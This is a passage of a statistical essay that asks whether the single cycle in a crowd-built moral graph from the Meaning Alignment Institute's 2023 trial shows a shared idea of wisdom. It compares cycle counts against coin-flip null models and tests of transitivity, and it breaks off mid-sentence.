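# Do few cycles in a crowd-built graph of wiser values show a shared idea of wisdom?

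## How the graph was built and how many cycles it had

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for collecting values from a large group of people and finding out which ones the group considers wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed it to settle how a language model such as ChatGPT should behave when its users disagree about what matters. All three belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the work through a grant programme on democratic input to AI. The method produces a *moral graph*, whose nodes are short written statements of values. An arrow from one value to another means that participants judged the second wiser in a stated kind of situation.

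The institute tried the method on 500 Americans in 2023. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small *cycle*, a chain of arrows that leads back to the value where it started. Klingefjord and colleagues mention the single cycle when they call the graph coherent. Having so few circular rankings seems surprising, since the participants had been arguing about abortion, child-rearing and the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. How surprising it is depends on how the arrows were made.

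### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" in a narrow sense based on the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it connects the choice with something the person wants to honour. Each value is written on a *values card*, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of what a person attends to when choosing by that value. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists moments when a user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

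The cards include the list because people can use the same word for different values. One person who cares about honesty attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim, another to phrasings that a listener could misread, and a third to a bodily sense of whether the words are true. This scheme treats these as three values, each with its own card. The list also makes later comparisons clearer. If raters compared only single words, an arrow from "honesty" to "kindness" would combine judgments about several different pairs of values, so its meaning would be unclear.

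A chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, interviews each participant and drafts the cards. The participant first picks a contentious question that a user might put to ChatGPT and says what ChatGPT should consider in answering it. The chatbot then asks about choices the participant has made, the good that a rule or slogan is meant to protect, and people the participant admires. One participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the user should do what Jesus would want. After several questions about the participant's past, including a time in college when the participant feared being pregnant, the chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence". The participant accepted it, but only for conversations with fellow Christians. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

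Many of these cards overlap, so the software merges them. It keeps a pool of canonical cards, which starts empty. For each new card, it looks for cards in the pool with similar lists and prompts a language model to decide whether any of them describes the same value. The main test is whether someone following one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of a new one and rates how well it fits. Klingefjord and colleagues later asked participants about the merged cards, and 95% felt well represented. Merging matters for cycles because two arrows can form a chain only where they meet at the same card, and without merging, arrows from several hundred people would rarely share a card.

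Participants then look at a selection of cards, their own and other people's, and mark the ones they think wise for the question they chose. The graph's arrows come from the last stage, not from these votes, which don't show which of two values is wiser.

### From two cards to an arrow

The paper defines "wiser" as a relation between two values, for one person, in one *context*. A context is a short label, such as "when the user is in distress", that limits where an arrow applies. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. The two main reasons are that A may have clarified what was really important about B, an idea taken from Taylor, or that A may balance B against other important values, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

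In the technical sense, "wiser" means roughly that one value makes the other unnecessary. This is stricter than preference. A parent can come to care more about a happy household than about a child's curiosity without the first value having absorbed the second, and in the paper's terms that would be a shift in focus. Only moves like the one from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" count as a gain in wisdom, because, according to the paper, both values were always about a sense of achievement and the second gets at it better. A proposed move of this kind is an *upgrade*.

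Members of the public would probably struggle to apply that definition to two abstract lists. Raters therefore read *transition stories*, short first-person accounts, written by GPT-4, of someone making the upgrade. In the story for discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to rely on routines and role models and often felt exhausted and uninspired. After a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy, the narrator reads eagerly for hours without needing discipline, and concludes that curiosity can produce growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. The rater sees the two cards alongside the story and answers whether the narrator became wiser.

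Each participant judges three stories, which the software picks for being close in theme to the participant's own value. The 2024 paper lists three answers: yes, no and not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial, lists four kinds of vote: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. It isn't obvious how to reconcile the two lists. The difference matters because a rater can vote for the reverse arrow by answering "decrease", but not by answering "no".

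If a majority of raters agree that the narrator became wiser, and the upgrade passes some further checks for disagreement, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and attaches the context. The question uses the everyday word "wiser", and the Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that it treats a yes as a proxy for the judgment that the new value is more comprehensive than the old.

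### What a cycle would look like

Take three values from the parenting question: discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment. Suppose, contrary to what happened in the trial, that for the context "when motivation is an issue" most raters judged

- curiosity wiser than discipline,
- a healthy family environment wiser than curiosity, and
- discipline wiser than a healthy family environment.

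The three arrows form a cycle. Anyone who starts at discipline and keeps moving to the wiser value returns to discipline after three steps, so no list of the three from least to most wise fits all the arrows. A graph with no cycles is called *acyclic*, and its values can always be listed in at least one order that fits every arrow.

Under the paper's definition, the cycle is stranger than an inconsistent ranking. Curiosity would make discipline unnecessary, family would make curiosity unnecessary, and discipline would make family unnecessary, so a parent could drop all three values, each because of another they had also dropped. The cycle can appear even if no single rater holds such a view, because different people judge different stories and the software pools their verdicts.

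Cycles also interfere with finding the winning values in a context. Klingefjord and colleagues do this with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, which scores a node highly when other high-scoring nodes point to it. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A. PageRank then counts the first judgment as indirect support for D, although the first participant may never have seen D. This makes sense only if "wiser than" is transitive, meaning that D must also be wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume a level of transitivity. They think the assumption holds for at least one step and that further steps need more research. Their survey evidence for it is indirect. After the trial they showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted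 less wise, and 89% found their value's position fair. In a cycle the assumption fails, because PageRank passes support for each value on to its rivals and then back again.

### The 2023 trial

The institute recruited its 500 participants through Prolific, an online panel for research studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The authors chose the three scenarios to be divisive: a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what to do, a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do homework and spends all his time at the computer, and a user who asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

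With three stories each, 500 people could make at most 1,500 judgments. If all of those judgments had been about upgrades that ended up in the graph, each of the 100 arrows would rest on 15 judgments on average. The true average must be lower, since some judgments went to upgrades that failed.

Klingefjord and colleagues write in their description of the method that a representative sample of Americans built "a coherent graph with only one small cycle". A footnote in their discussion of limitations adds that they ignored that cycle's edges when they aggregated the graph, so the version they used to compute winning values had no cycles. Unfortunately, they don't give the cycle's length or name the values in it. A loop among three abortion values would call for a different interpretation than a loop among three ways of motivating a child.

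The October 2023 report does not quite match these figures. In it, the institute counts 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, while the paper reports 100 edges in the finished graph. The report also says the process makes no edges where there "would be loops in the graph", and it mentions no surviving cycle. Later data or a lower vote threshold could explain the difference in edges, but that is a guess. The paper's figure of one cycle is the better one to use because the paper is later and more formal, though there is some doubt about exactly which set of edges that count covers.

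One small graph is weak evidence, so a second one would help a good deal. In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to run 100 cases with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting participants and running the models would cost $50,000. The 2024 paper mentions a "new, larger moral graph" that its authors were already using to fine-tune a model, but that graph appears to have been synthetic. An undated project page of the institute lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded work in progress, while its proposals to use moral graphs with real constituencies, for example on San Francisco housing policy, are listed without funding. Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a completed grant request that raised $5,550, also gives generating synthetic data as the next step. The institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the model that followed in 2024, was trained on conversations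 produced by a chain of prompts, and it came with no paper or cycle count. Even a published count for a synthetic graph would not help much here, because a graph filled in by a language model has no human raters whose agreement could be measured.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the 2023 trial as its case study and lists as an open question whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. None of the titles of the Meaning Alignment Institute's posts up to February 2026 mentions a second graph. As far as the institute's published work shows, nobody has reported a cycle count for a larger or later moral graph, so the case rests on one graph from one country.

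### What the authors made of it

The fullest account of what cycles would mean, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (August 2023), predates the data. In it, Edelman and Klingefjord described the moral graph as resting on a shared sense of which values are wiser, and asked when it would be fair to count indirect votes. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect declared Betty a good judge in this part of the graph, so perhaps Alice's vote should count for Carla's value too. They thought this especially fair if the graph has no cycles. Such a graph, they wrote, has a clear "wisdom gradient", and users roughly agree on it even when they vote for different values.

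The post predicted that some participants would treat the exercise as a contest and claim that their own group's value was the more comprehensive one, whatever they thought about wisdom. Groups A and B would then give opposing answers, which would create cycles. The hope was that cycles would otherwise be rare, so they could serve as a warning sign. Where this conflict appeared, the post proposed unwinding the edges and erasing the votes, so that the method would openly fail on that issue and leave it to a procedure better suited to deciding who wins. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues also expect cycles where a question is fundamentally about win-lose power dynamics, and suggest separate personalised models or ordinary voting for those cases.

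The authors committed to this reading before they saw the result, which counts in their favour. They hoped for few cycles and found one, on topics where group conflict was easy to expect. But they had also built the process to keep group conflict out. The August post describes each of its three stages as a filter against such conflict: the interview screens out collective goals, the selection screen asks for wise values rather than advantageous ones, and the comparison screen presumes that a balance exists. The paper explains the graph's coherence in a similar way. The authors argue that many conflicts dissolve once a slogan is replaced by the value behind it, or once two values turn out to belong to different contexts, and that others end when both sides accept a third value as wiser. They leave any remaining conflicts out of the graph.

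In October 2023 the institute explained "coherent" as meaning that the result "does not point in multiple conflicting directions that cancel each other out". That describes only the graph's arrows. The shared sense of wisdom in the August post is in the participants' minds, so it has to be inferred from the arrows. In psychological measurement, the inference is that the raters' answers reflect a *shared construct*, one underlying quality that they all track when they answer. The competing explanation is an *elicitation artifact*, a pattern that comes from how the designers chose, worded or filtered the questions and would appear whatever the raters thought.

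The discipline-and-curiosity story shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart using only the finished graph. One rater may say yes because the narrator has understood what discipline was for, another because the narrator ends up happier, and a third because the story announces a realisation and it seems rude to disagree. All three answers contribute to the same arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They wrote the stories to suggest the right kind of upgrade, which they say makes it more likely, but does not guarantee, that raters mean "wiser" in the sense they intended.

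## Why few cycles could point to a shared idea of wisdom

The best argument for a shared construct is that the arrows mostly fit together even though each participant judged only three stories. Different people produced the different arrows, and nobody could adjust an answer to fit the rest of the graph. If a hundred strangers each lifted a few pairs of stones and reported which stone in each pair was heavier, their reports would mostly fit one order from lightest to heaviest, because they can all feel weight. If they answered on a whim instead, nothing would make their reports fit together, and loops would turn up. The moral graph, with its 100 arrows and one small cycle, looks more like the reports about weight.

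### One scale, judged with errors

Statisticians describe the stones with a latent-score model. Every item has a score on one scale that nobody observes directly, and people compare two scores with some error. For a moral graph, the score would be how wise a value is in a given context. The most common version goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

P(a rater judges B wiser than A) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(A) − s(B)))

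Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two values. When the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either value. If B is ahead by one point, the rater picks B 73% of the time, and if B is ahead by three points, 95% of the time. Most mistakes therefore happen when the scores are close.

Moral judgments seem to behave somewhat like this. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) fitted the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. On contentious pairs, participants changed their answers more often when the model gave the two patients similar scores. But each person had a separate scale, and the moral graph would need one that many people share.

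If raters shared a scale of wisdom, their majority judgments would follow a rule that statisticians call weak stochastic transitivity. If most raters would judge B wiser than A, and most would judge C wiser than B, then most would also judge C wiser than A. The Bradley-Terry model implies this rule and also requires the gaps between scores to add up, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. With a shared scale and enough raters for each arrow, the majorities would contain no cycles, and any cycle in a real graph would come from error.

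Klingefjord and colleagues don't need a single scale for all values. They report that participants saw neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as better, since each matters in its own way. A single scale can treat such a pair only as a near-tie. A looser version would have many short scales, one for each theme, with no ranking across themes. The arithmetic below applies to both versions, since it concerns only three values at a time.

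### How often three arrows form a cycle

The smallest place where a cycle of three can appear is a *compared triangle*, meaning three values of which raters compared all three pairs. Suppose the true order, from least to most wise, is A, B, C. The correct arrows are then A→B, B→C and A→C. Suppose also that each arrow points the wrong way with probability e, independently of the others. Three arrows can point in eight combinations, and only two of those are cycles:

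- A→B→C→A, where only the arrow between A and C is wrong. This has probability (1 − e)²e.
- A→C→B→A, where the arrow between A and C is right and the other two are wrong. This has probability e²(1 − e).

Adding them gives e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e], which is just e(1 − e).

Even if raters choose at random, so that e is 0.5, only a quarter of compared triangles are cyclic and the other three quarters look orderly.

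The formula treats all three arrows as equally error-prone, so it overstates how many cycles a shared scale would produce. On a Bradley-Terry scale, A and C are further apart than either is from B, so raters put them in the wrong order less often, and this is the only single mistake that creates a cycle. The last column of the table gives the results if the three scores are evenly spaced and e is the error rate for neighbours only.

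| Chance that an arrow is wrong (e) | Cyclic triangles, equal errors | Cyclic triangles, evenly spaced Bradley-Terry scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (coin flips) | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.5% |

The cycle rate barely distinguishes raters with a weak grasp of the order from raters with none. In the top row of the table, raters whose arrows are right 60% of the time produce cycles in 24% of triangles under equal errors, against 25% for raters who guess at random. If the error rate e is written as ½ − d, where d is how far the arrows lean towards the truth, the cycle rate is ¼ − d², so a lean of ten percentage points lowers it by only one. In 1,000 separate triangles, the expected count is 240 cycles for the weak signal and 250 for random guessing, while chance typically moves the count by about 14. Evenly spaced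 Bradley-Terry scores help only a little in that row.

Cycle counts are thus a poor way to detect a weak shared idea of wisdom, but they work better for a strong one if there are enough triangles to count.

### What error rate to expect

Nobody seems to have measured e for judgments about gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues report no case of a participant judging the same story twice, which is normal for the field. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of these, only 56 reported whether the same annotator gave consistent answers at different times.

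Psychologists and philosophers have done it for other moral questions, though. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. Between 8% and 20% of people switched sides of the scale, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14%. If each answer is independently a slip with probability r, the two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which has probability 2r(1 − r). A 14% reversal rate therefore corresponds to an r of about 8%.

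The kidney studies are closer to the moral graph, since participants chose between two options. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs of patients, shuffling the layout to make the repeats harder to recognise. Participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contentious ones.

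A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed around 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these changes. Some participants came to rely more on the one feature they cared about most, which could reflect fatigue or a considered view taking shape. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't settle which.

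Newer data on AI replies suggest somewhat higher slip rates, but they measure preference, not moral judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons between two replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. By the calculation above, that is a slip rate of roughly 20%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports more dramatic cases, such as an annotator who scored the same neutral reply 87 once and 54 another time. Those cases come from a search for inconsistencies, so they show that large swings happen but not how often.

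My reading of these numbers would be misleading if it stopped at slips, because a rater can also disagree with other people consistently.

One contentious pair in the Boerstler study shows the difference between slips and lasting disagreement. Participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time, yet the crowd split 53% to 47%. If everyone had shared one view and slipped 14% of the time, the split would have been about 86% to 14%, so most of the disagreement was between people whose own views were fairly stable. The slip rate is therefore a minimum for e, and a trial that asks each question once can't separate slips from lasting disagreement.

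A slip rate of 10% to 20% seems reasonable for a single rater on a hard moral comparison. Comparisons in the moral graph are probably hard, since the software compares values with similar themes. But an arrow needs a majority, and a majority is wrong less often than a single rater if slips are independent. With five raters, the majority would be wrong about 1% of the time at a 10% slip rate and about 6% of the time at a 20% slip rate. By the equal-errors formula, between 1% and 5% of compared triangles would then be cyclic.

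If participants shared a scale and slips were their only problem, the graph should have had hardly any cycles. It had one, which fits well. But slips cancel out only if they are independent. All the raters of an upgrade read the same story, written to make the upgrade plausible, and a story that misleads one rater may well mislead the others.

### How much a triangle without a cycle is worth

Other explanations may fit the observation just as well, so a good fit is not enough. The usual way to compare two explanations is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither explanation.

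One compared triangle with no cycle is weak evidence that raters share a scale. If they do and e is 0.1, a compared triangle has a 91% chance of having no cycle. If they choose by coin toss, the chance is 75%. The lack of a cycle therefore favors a shared scale by a factor of 0.91/0.75, or about 1.2. Even if raters never made errors, the factor would be 1/0.75, or about 1.33, so someone who thought a shared scale was 50% likely should raise that to no more than 57%.

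Several triangles give stronger evidence than one. Ten triangles without a cycle, none of which share an arrow, favour a shared scale over coin flips by about 7 to 1 if e is 0.1, and by about 3 to 1 if e is 0.2. If one of the ten is cyclic, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1 in both cases. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many triangles the trial compared. A graph with 100 arrows among 85 values may not contain many.

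The ratio also depends on which rival explanation is considered. Random choice is the easiest to rule out, and few people would have believed it anyway. If raters all responded to some other quality, such as how happy the narrator ends up, their arrows would form just as few cycles, and the ratio would be close to 1.

Raters who share a ranking and make no errors cannot produce a cycle, so many cycles would have been evidence against a shared ranking. Each cyclic triangle multiplies the odds of a shared ranking by 0.36 when e is 0.1. But an absence of cycles doesn't prove that raters share a ranking, because a computer can sort any acyclic graph into an order, even if no rater had that order in mind.

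A graph with no cycles can still contain a circular pattern. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov split a set of comparisons into a part that one scale can explain and a part that is purely circular. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 by two points, item 2 beats item 3 by two points, and item 1 beats item 3 by one point. There is no cycle, and the order is 1, 2, 3. But if all three items lay on one scale, the gaps would add up and item 1 would beat item 3 by four points. Their method splits this pattern into an ordinary ranking and a circular part that is too weak to reverse an arrow.

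Detecting that in a moral graph would require knowing the size of each majority as well as its direction. The Meaning Alignment Institute has released a data export, so someone may be able to check. This test would be more sensitive than counting cycles.

### The trial's other evidence

Other evidence doesn't come from the shape of the graph. In the survey after the trial, for example, 89% of participants thought their value was fairly placed between a less wise and a wiser neighbour.

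In the main text, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this result as being about fairness. In an appendix, they instead write that 89% of people with a "less wise" value, when asked, endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix version would be much better evidence of a shared idea of wisdom, because people often accept a fair vote that they lost without coming to think that the winner was right.

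In both versions, participants learned how others had voted before they answered, so some may have agreed because they saw the point, and others because they deferred to the group or didn't care enough to object. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a design that could help here. Participants give a verdict on a moral dilemma, see information about other people's views, and then give a final verdict, while a control group does an unrelated task in between. The moral graph survey collected no verdict before participants learned the votes. A simpler check would be to swap the two neighbours for a random half of participants. If 80% of them also called the reversed placement fair, the 89% would mean very little.

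The figure is still some evidence, because few people complained even though they had strong views on abortion and the Capitol riot and a direct opportunity to object.

The cross-party result may be stronger evidence, because it concerns the arrows themselves. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values, then agreed that a third was wiser than either. Such cases should have been rare if participants had just backed their own side, so the result counts against the contest between groups that the authors had expected to cause cycles.

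The strength of this evidence depends on how often such instances would occur by chance, and the report gives neither a count nor a baseline. A footnote explains that the institute searched its data for a Republican who voted for value A and a Democrat who voted for value B, where both judged C wiser than their own choice, so one matching pair is enough. If five Republicans who chose A and five Democrats who chose B each tossed a coin to decide whether C was wiser, the chance of at least one matching pair would be 94%. A better test would compare the share of each party that endorsed each arrow, to see whether the two shares rise and fall together.

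The fairness survey doesn't test transitivity, though Klingefjord and colleagues cite it when they write that transitivity "seems to hold" for at least one step. Call the participant's value V, the less wise neighbour L and the wiser neighbour W. Transitivity means that someone who accepts the arrows L→V and V→W should also judge W wiser than L. Participants judged V's place between L and W, which covers the first two arrows but not L→W. To test transitivity, the researchers would have to show participants a story about moving directly from L to W, without telling them how anyone else had voted.

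## Few compared pairs and the number of cycles chance would give

A cycle can appear only where the compared pairs form a loop. If raters compare discipline with curiosity, and curiosity with a healthy family environment, but never discipline with a healthy family environment, no set of answers about the three values can form a cycle.

A set of pairs with no loops is called a tree, or a forest if it falls into several separate pieces. The arrows in a tree always fit some order of the values, whatever the judges answered. We can build that order by starting with any value and adding the others one at a time, each time choosing a value that shares an arrow with one already listed. Because there are no loops, the new value shares an arrow with only one listed value, so it can go directly above or below that value, as the arrow requires. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in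 paired comparison data*, prove the corresponding result for a more sensitive family of tests. When the compared pairs form a tree, their test statistic is zero for any set of answers, so the test can never detect a lack of fit.

The chances for raters to contradict each other therefore depend on the number of independent loops:

independent loops = arrows − values + separate pieces

A triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 loop. Four values in a ring with one diagonal have 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 loops, which are the two triangles. The outer ring doesn't add a third because the two triangles together form it.

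If all 85 values in the trial's graph were connected, its 100 arrows formed 100 − 85 + 1 = 16 independent loops, so cycles were possible. Each additional separate piece of the graph would add one loop. This count assumes that every arrow joins a different pair of values. Arrows belong to contexts, so two arrows could in principle join the same pair, and each repeat would reduce the count by one.

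Sixteen independent loops is still very few. The 85 values can form 3,570 pairs, and the 100 arrows cover 2.8% of them. If raters had compared every pair, the graph would have had 3,486 independent loops, but the trial allowed at most 1,500 judgments, less than half a judgment per pair.

The 71 potential edges in the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report leave even less room for cycles. Connecting 85 values takes at least 84 edges, so if the graph already had 85 values, all 71 edges could have been there without forming a loop.

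### Coin flips on an evenly spread graph

A *null model* is a calculation of what the graph would look like if raters shared no notion of wisdom. In the simplest version, a separate coin flip decides each arrow's direction. If every pair in a loop of k arrows has been compared, the arrows can point in 2ᵏ combinations. Two of these are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 1/4 for a triangle, 1/8 for a loop of four arrows and 1/16 for a loop of five.

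The number of loops depends on which pairs raters compared. Suppose first that the 100 pairs are a random selection from the 3,570. There are 98,770 ways to pick three values from 85, and the chance that all three of their pairs are among the 100 is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3,570 × 3,569 × 3,568) ≈ 0.0000213

Multiplying the two gives about 2.1 compared triangles in the whole graph. Coin flips would make a quarter of them cyclic, or about 0.53 on average. The same calculation gives 3.5 loops of four arrows and 6.1 loops of five, which add 0.44 and 0.38 expected cycles. The expected total for lengths three to five is about 1.4 cycles, and the trial found one.

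Longer cycles complicate this a little. In a random directed graph, cycles are few and mostly short when the average number of arrows leaving each node is below one. Above one, a large graph develops a group of many nodes that can all reach each other, and cycles multiply. The trial's average was 100/85, or 1.18, which is near the threshold for such a small graph. The expected number of cycles of all lengths is 3.6, but that average is misleading because cycles share arrows, so a few random graphs have a dozen or more cycles and many have none. The standard formula for counting acyclic graphs gives about a 20% chance that coin flips would leave this graph with no cycle of any length.

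The chance of *at most one* cycle must be higher still. So if the pairs were evenly spread, the trial's result would raise the odds of an explanation against coin flips by a factor of less than 5, even if that explanation guaranteed an orderly graph. With only 71 pairs, coin flips would leave no cycles more than half of the time, and the factor would be below 2.

### What changes if the pairs come in clusters

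If a graph's arrows are spread evenly, the number of triangles depends mainly on how many connections each value has, and hardly at all on how many values there are. So if the same values and arrows are split into separate groups, each group has about as many triangles as the whole graph had before, unless the groups are very small.

The trial had three scenarios. If each had its own third of the values and arrows, the expected number of compared triangles would rise from 2.1 to about 6. A more extreme layout has 17 groups of five values, with six of the ten pairs in each group compared. That makes 102 arrows, nearly the same number as in the trial. Each group contains ten sets of three values, and the chance that a given set is a compared triangle is (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or one in six. The expected total is 28 triangles, and about 7 of them would be cyclic if the direction of each arrow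 were decided by a coin flip.

To see how much this matters, we can compare coin flips with a second explanation, a shared scale on which the majority gets 4% of arrows wrong. Under the shared scale, we expect 3.8% of compared triangles to be cyclic, by the earlier formula e(1 − e). The trial found a single cycle, which may have been longer than three arrows, so the graph had at most one cyclic triangle. The table gives the probability of at most one cyclic triangle under each explanation, using the Poisson distribution, which treats cyclic triangles as rare, independent events.

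| Layout of the compared pairs | Expected triangles | Expected cyclic triangles, coin flips | At most one cyclic, coin flips | At most one cyclic, shared scale | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly | 2.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 99.7% | 1.1 |
| Three separate scenarios | 6.0 | 1.5 | 56% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 17 groups of five | 28 | 7.1 | 0.7% | 70% | about 100 |

The same observation is almost no evidence against coin flips in the first row and strong evidence against them in the last. The Poisson ratio of 100 for the last row is, if anything, too low. Triangles in a group of five share arrows, and checking every possible arrangement gives a ratio of nearly 180. For this argument, that difference matters much less than the difference between either ratio and 1.1.

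### Which layout is likelier

The trial's pairs were almost certainly not spread evenly. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model sort the values into clusters whose members could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other, then write stories only for pairs within a cluster. They also matched stories to each participant's own value. Both steps concentrated the comparisons among similar values, so the layout was probably closer to the 17 groups than to the even spread. This helps the authors' case, since a clustered graph had more opportunities for cycles to form.

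It is hard to say how much closer, because clusters do not guarantee triangles. Suppose a cluster has one especially attractive value, and every story describes someone moving to it from one of the others. That cluster is a star and has no loops. If the graph's 100 arrows join different pairs, its clusters can't all be stars, but a mixture of stars and a few well-connected clusters would fit the totals.

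Chains have the same problem. In its October report, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a chain about how ChatGPT should handle diverse viewpoints. Participants thought it better to help people find mentors or explore the options than to list viewpoints in bullets, and better still to help them think critically about the perspectives. This chain has two comparisons. A cycle would require a third, between the bulleted list and critical thinking, and the report doesn't mention one.

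Klingefjord and colleagues do not report the number of compared triangles, or even the number of separate pieces of the graph. Counting them in the institute's data export should take a few lines of code. I think the triangle count is the most useful missing number in this part of the argument, because without it the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to over 100.

### Shuffling the directions

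Somebody with the list of pairs could avoid guessing the layout altogether. The control has four steps:

1. Take the pairs exactly as the trial compared them.
2. Flip a coin for the direction of each arrow, and count the cycles.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. See how often the shuffled graphs have as few cycles as the real one.

Because the pairs stay fixed, every shuffled graph has the same clusters, stars and chains as the real graph. The trial's result would be unremarkable if 90% of the shuffles had at most one cycle. If fewer than 1% did, coin flips would be an implausible explanation, and the paper could report that percentage as evidence against them.

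The real and shuffled graphs need the same rule for counting cycles, because a small group of linked values can contain several overlapping cycles that someone could reasonably count as one. The list of compared pairs should also include those that never became arrows, because a filter applied only to the real graph would make it look more orderly than the shuffled ones. To apply the same filter to both, the control would have to shuffle individual votes and then run the trial's own rules on them.

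The control tests only the coin-flip explanation, so it can't tell wisdom from some other quality that raters share.

### The classical count of circular triads

Counting cycles against chance is an old idea. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *circular triads*, which are cyclic triangles, among items that a judge has compared in every possible pair. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, give the resulting coefficient of consistency for an odd number of items n as

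ζ = 1 − 24N / (n³ − n)

where N is the number of circular triads. (For even n, the denominator is n³ − 4n.) The fraction divides N by the largest number of circular triads that n items can have. A perfect order scores 1, and the most circular arrangement possible scores 0.

With 85 values, there can be at most 25,585 circular triads, and coin flips would give nearly that many, about 24,693 on average, for a coefficient of 0.03. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a rock-paper-scissors model in which items belong to three equal groups. Each group always beats the next, and coin flips decide the comparisons within groups. In a large set of items, a quarter of the triads are circular, the same share as when coin flips decide every comparison. We therefore can't tell from a high count whether raters answered at random or have a firm but circular pattern of judgments.

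Comparing every pair of 85 items would give 98,770 triangles, enough to make obvious the weak signal that was nearly invisible in 1,000. If coin flips set the arrows, the number of cycles would typically vary by only about 136 from one set of 85 items to another. If arrows were right just 60% of the time, the expected number would fall to about 23,700, which is below chance by roughly seven times that typical variation.

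The coefficient makes sense only when raters have compared every pair. In a complete comparison, every longer cycle contains a circular triad, so counting triads detects any cycle. When pairs are missing, four values can form a ring of arrows with neither diagonal compared, and that ring adds nothing to the count. The scaling is also misleading when pairs are missing, because random choices can score as high as consistent ones. The formula gives 0.99996, almost perfect consistency, for the moral graph's 85 values and one circular triad, and coin flips on the evenly spread graph would score just as well because they produce half a circular triad on average.

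Comparing every pair of 85 values with five judgments per pair would take 17,850 judgments, or 5,950 participants at three stories each. Ten values have only 45 pairs, which form 120 triangles, so five judgments per pair would take 225 judgments from 75 participants. Coin flips would make about 30 of those triangles cyclic, while a shared scale with a 4% error rate would make about 5 cyclic. The trial had enough participants to do this for six sets of ten values. That would have given less information about the other values, but it would have tested transitivity much better than 100 arrows spread over 85 values.

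### Tests for sparse comparisons

Singh and Davidov designed their tests partly because the classical count wastes information by using only the direction of each majority and only three items at a time. Their main test fits the best single scale to all the comparisons at once, then adds up the squared gaps between the observed and fitted differences. If the sum is larger than noise would produce, one scale doesn't fit.

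One of their simulations had 30 items, ten comparisons of every pair, and two planted circular triads. The Kendall-Smith count detected the intransitivity in 7.8% of runs, a version that used the sizes of the differences detected it in 50%, and the new test in 82%. These figures are for complete comparisons, which contain many triangles. The trial's cycle count also uses only directions, and its graph has far fewer compared pairs, so it may also miss intransitivity.

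Singh and Davidov also extend the method to sparse graphs, where most pairs have no comparison and the rest have only one. They call it somewhat unexpected that this can work at all. It needs strong assumptions:

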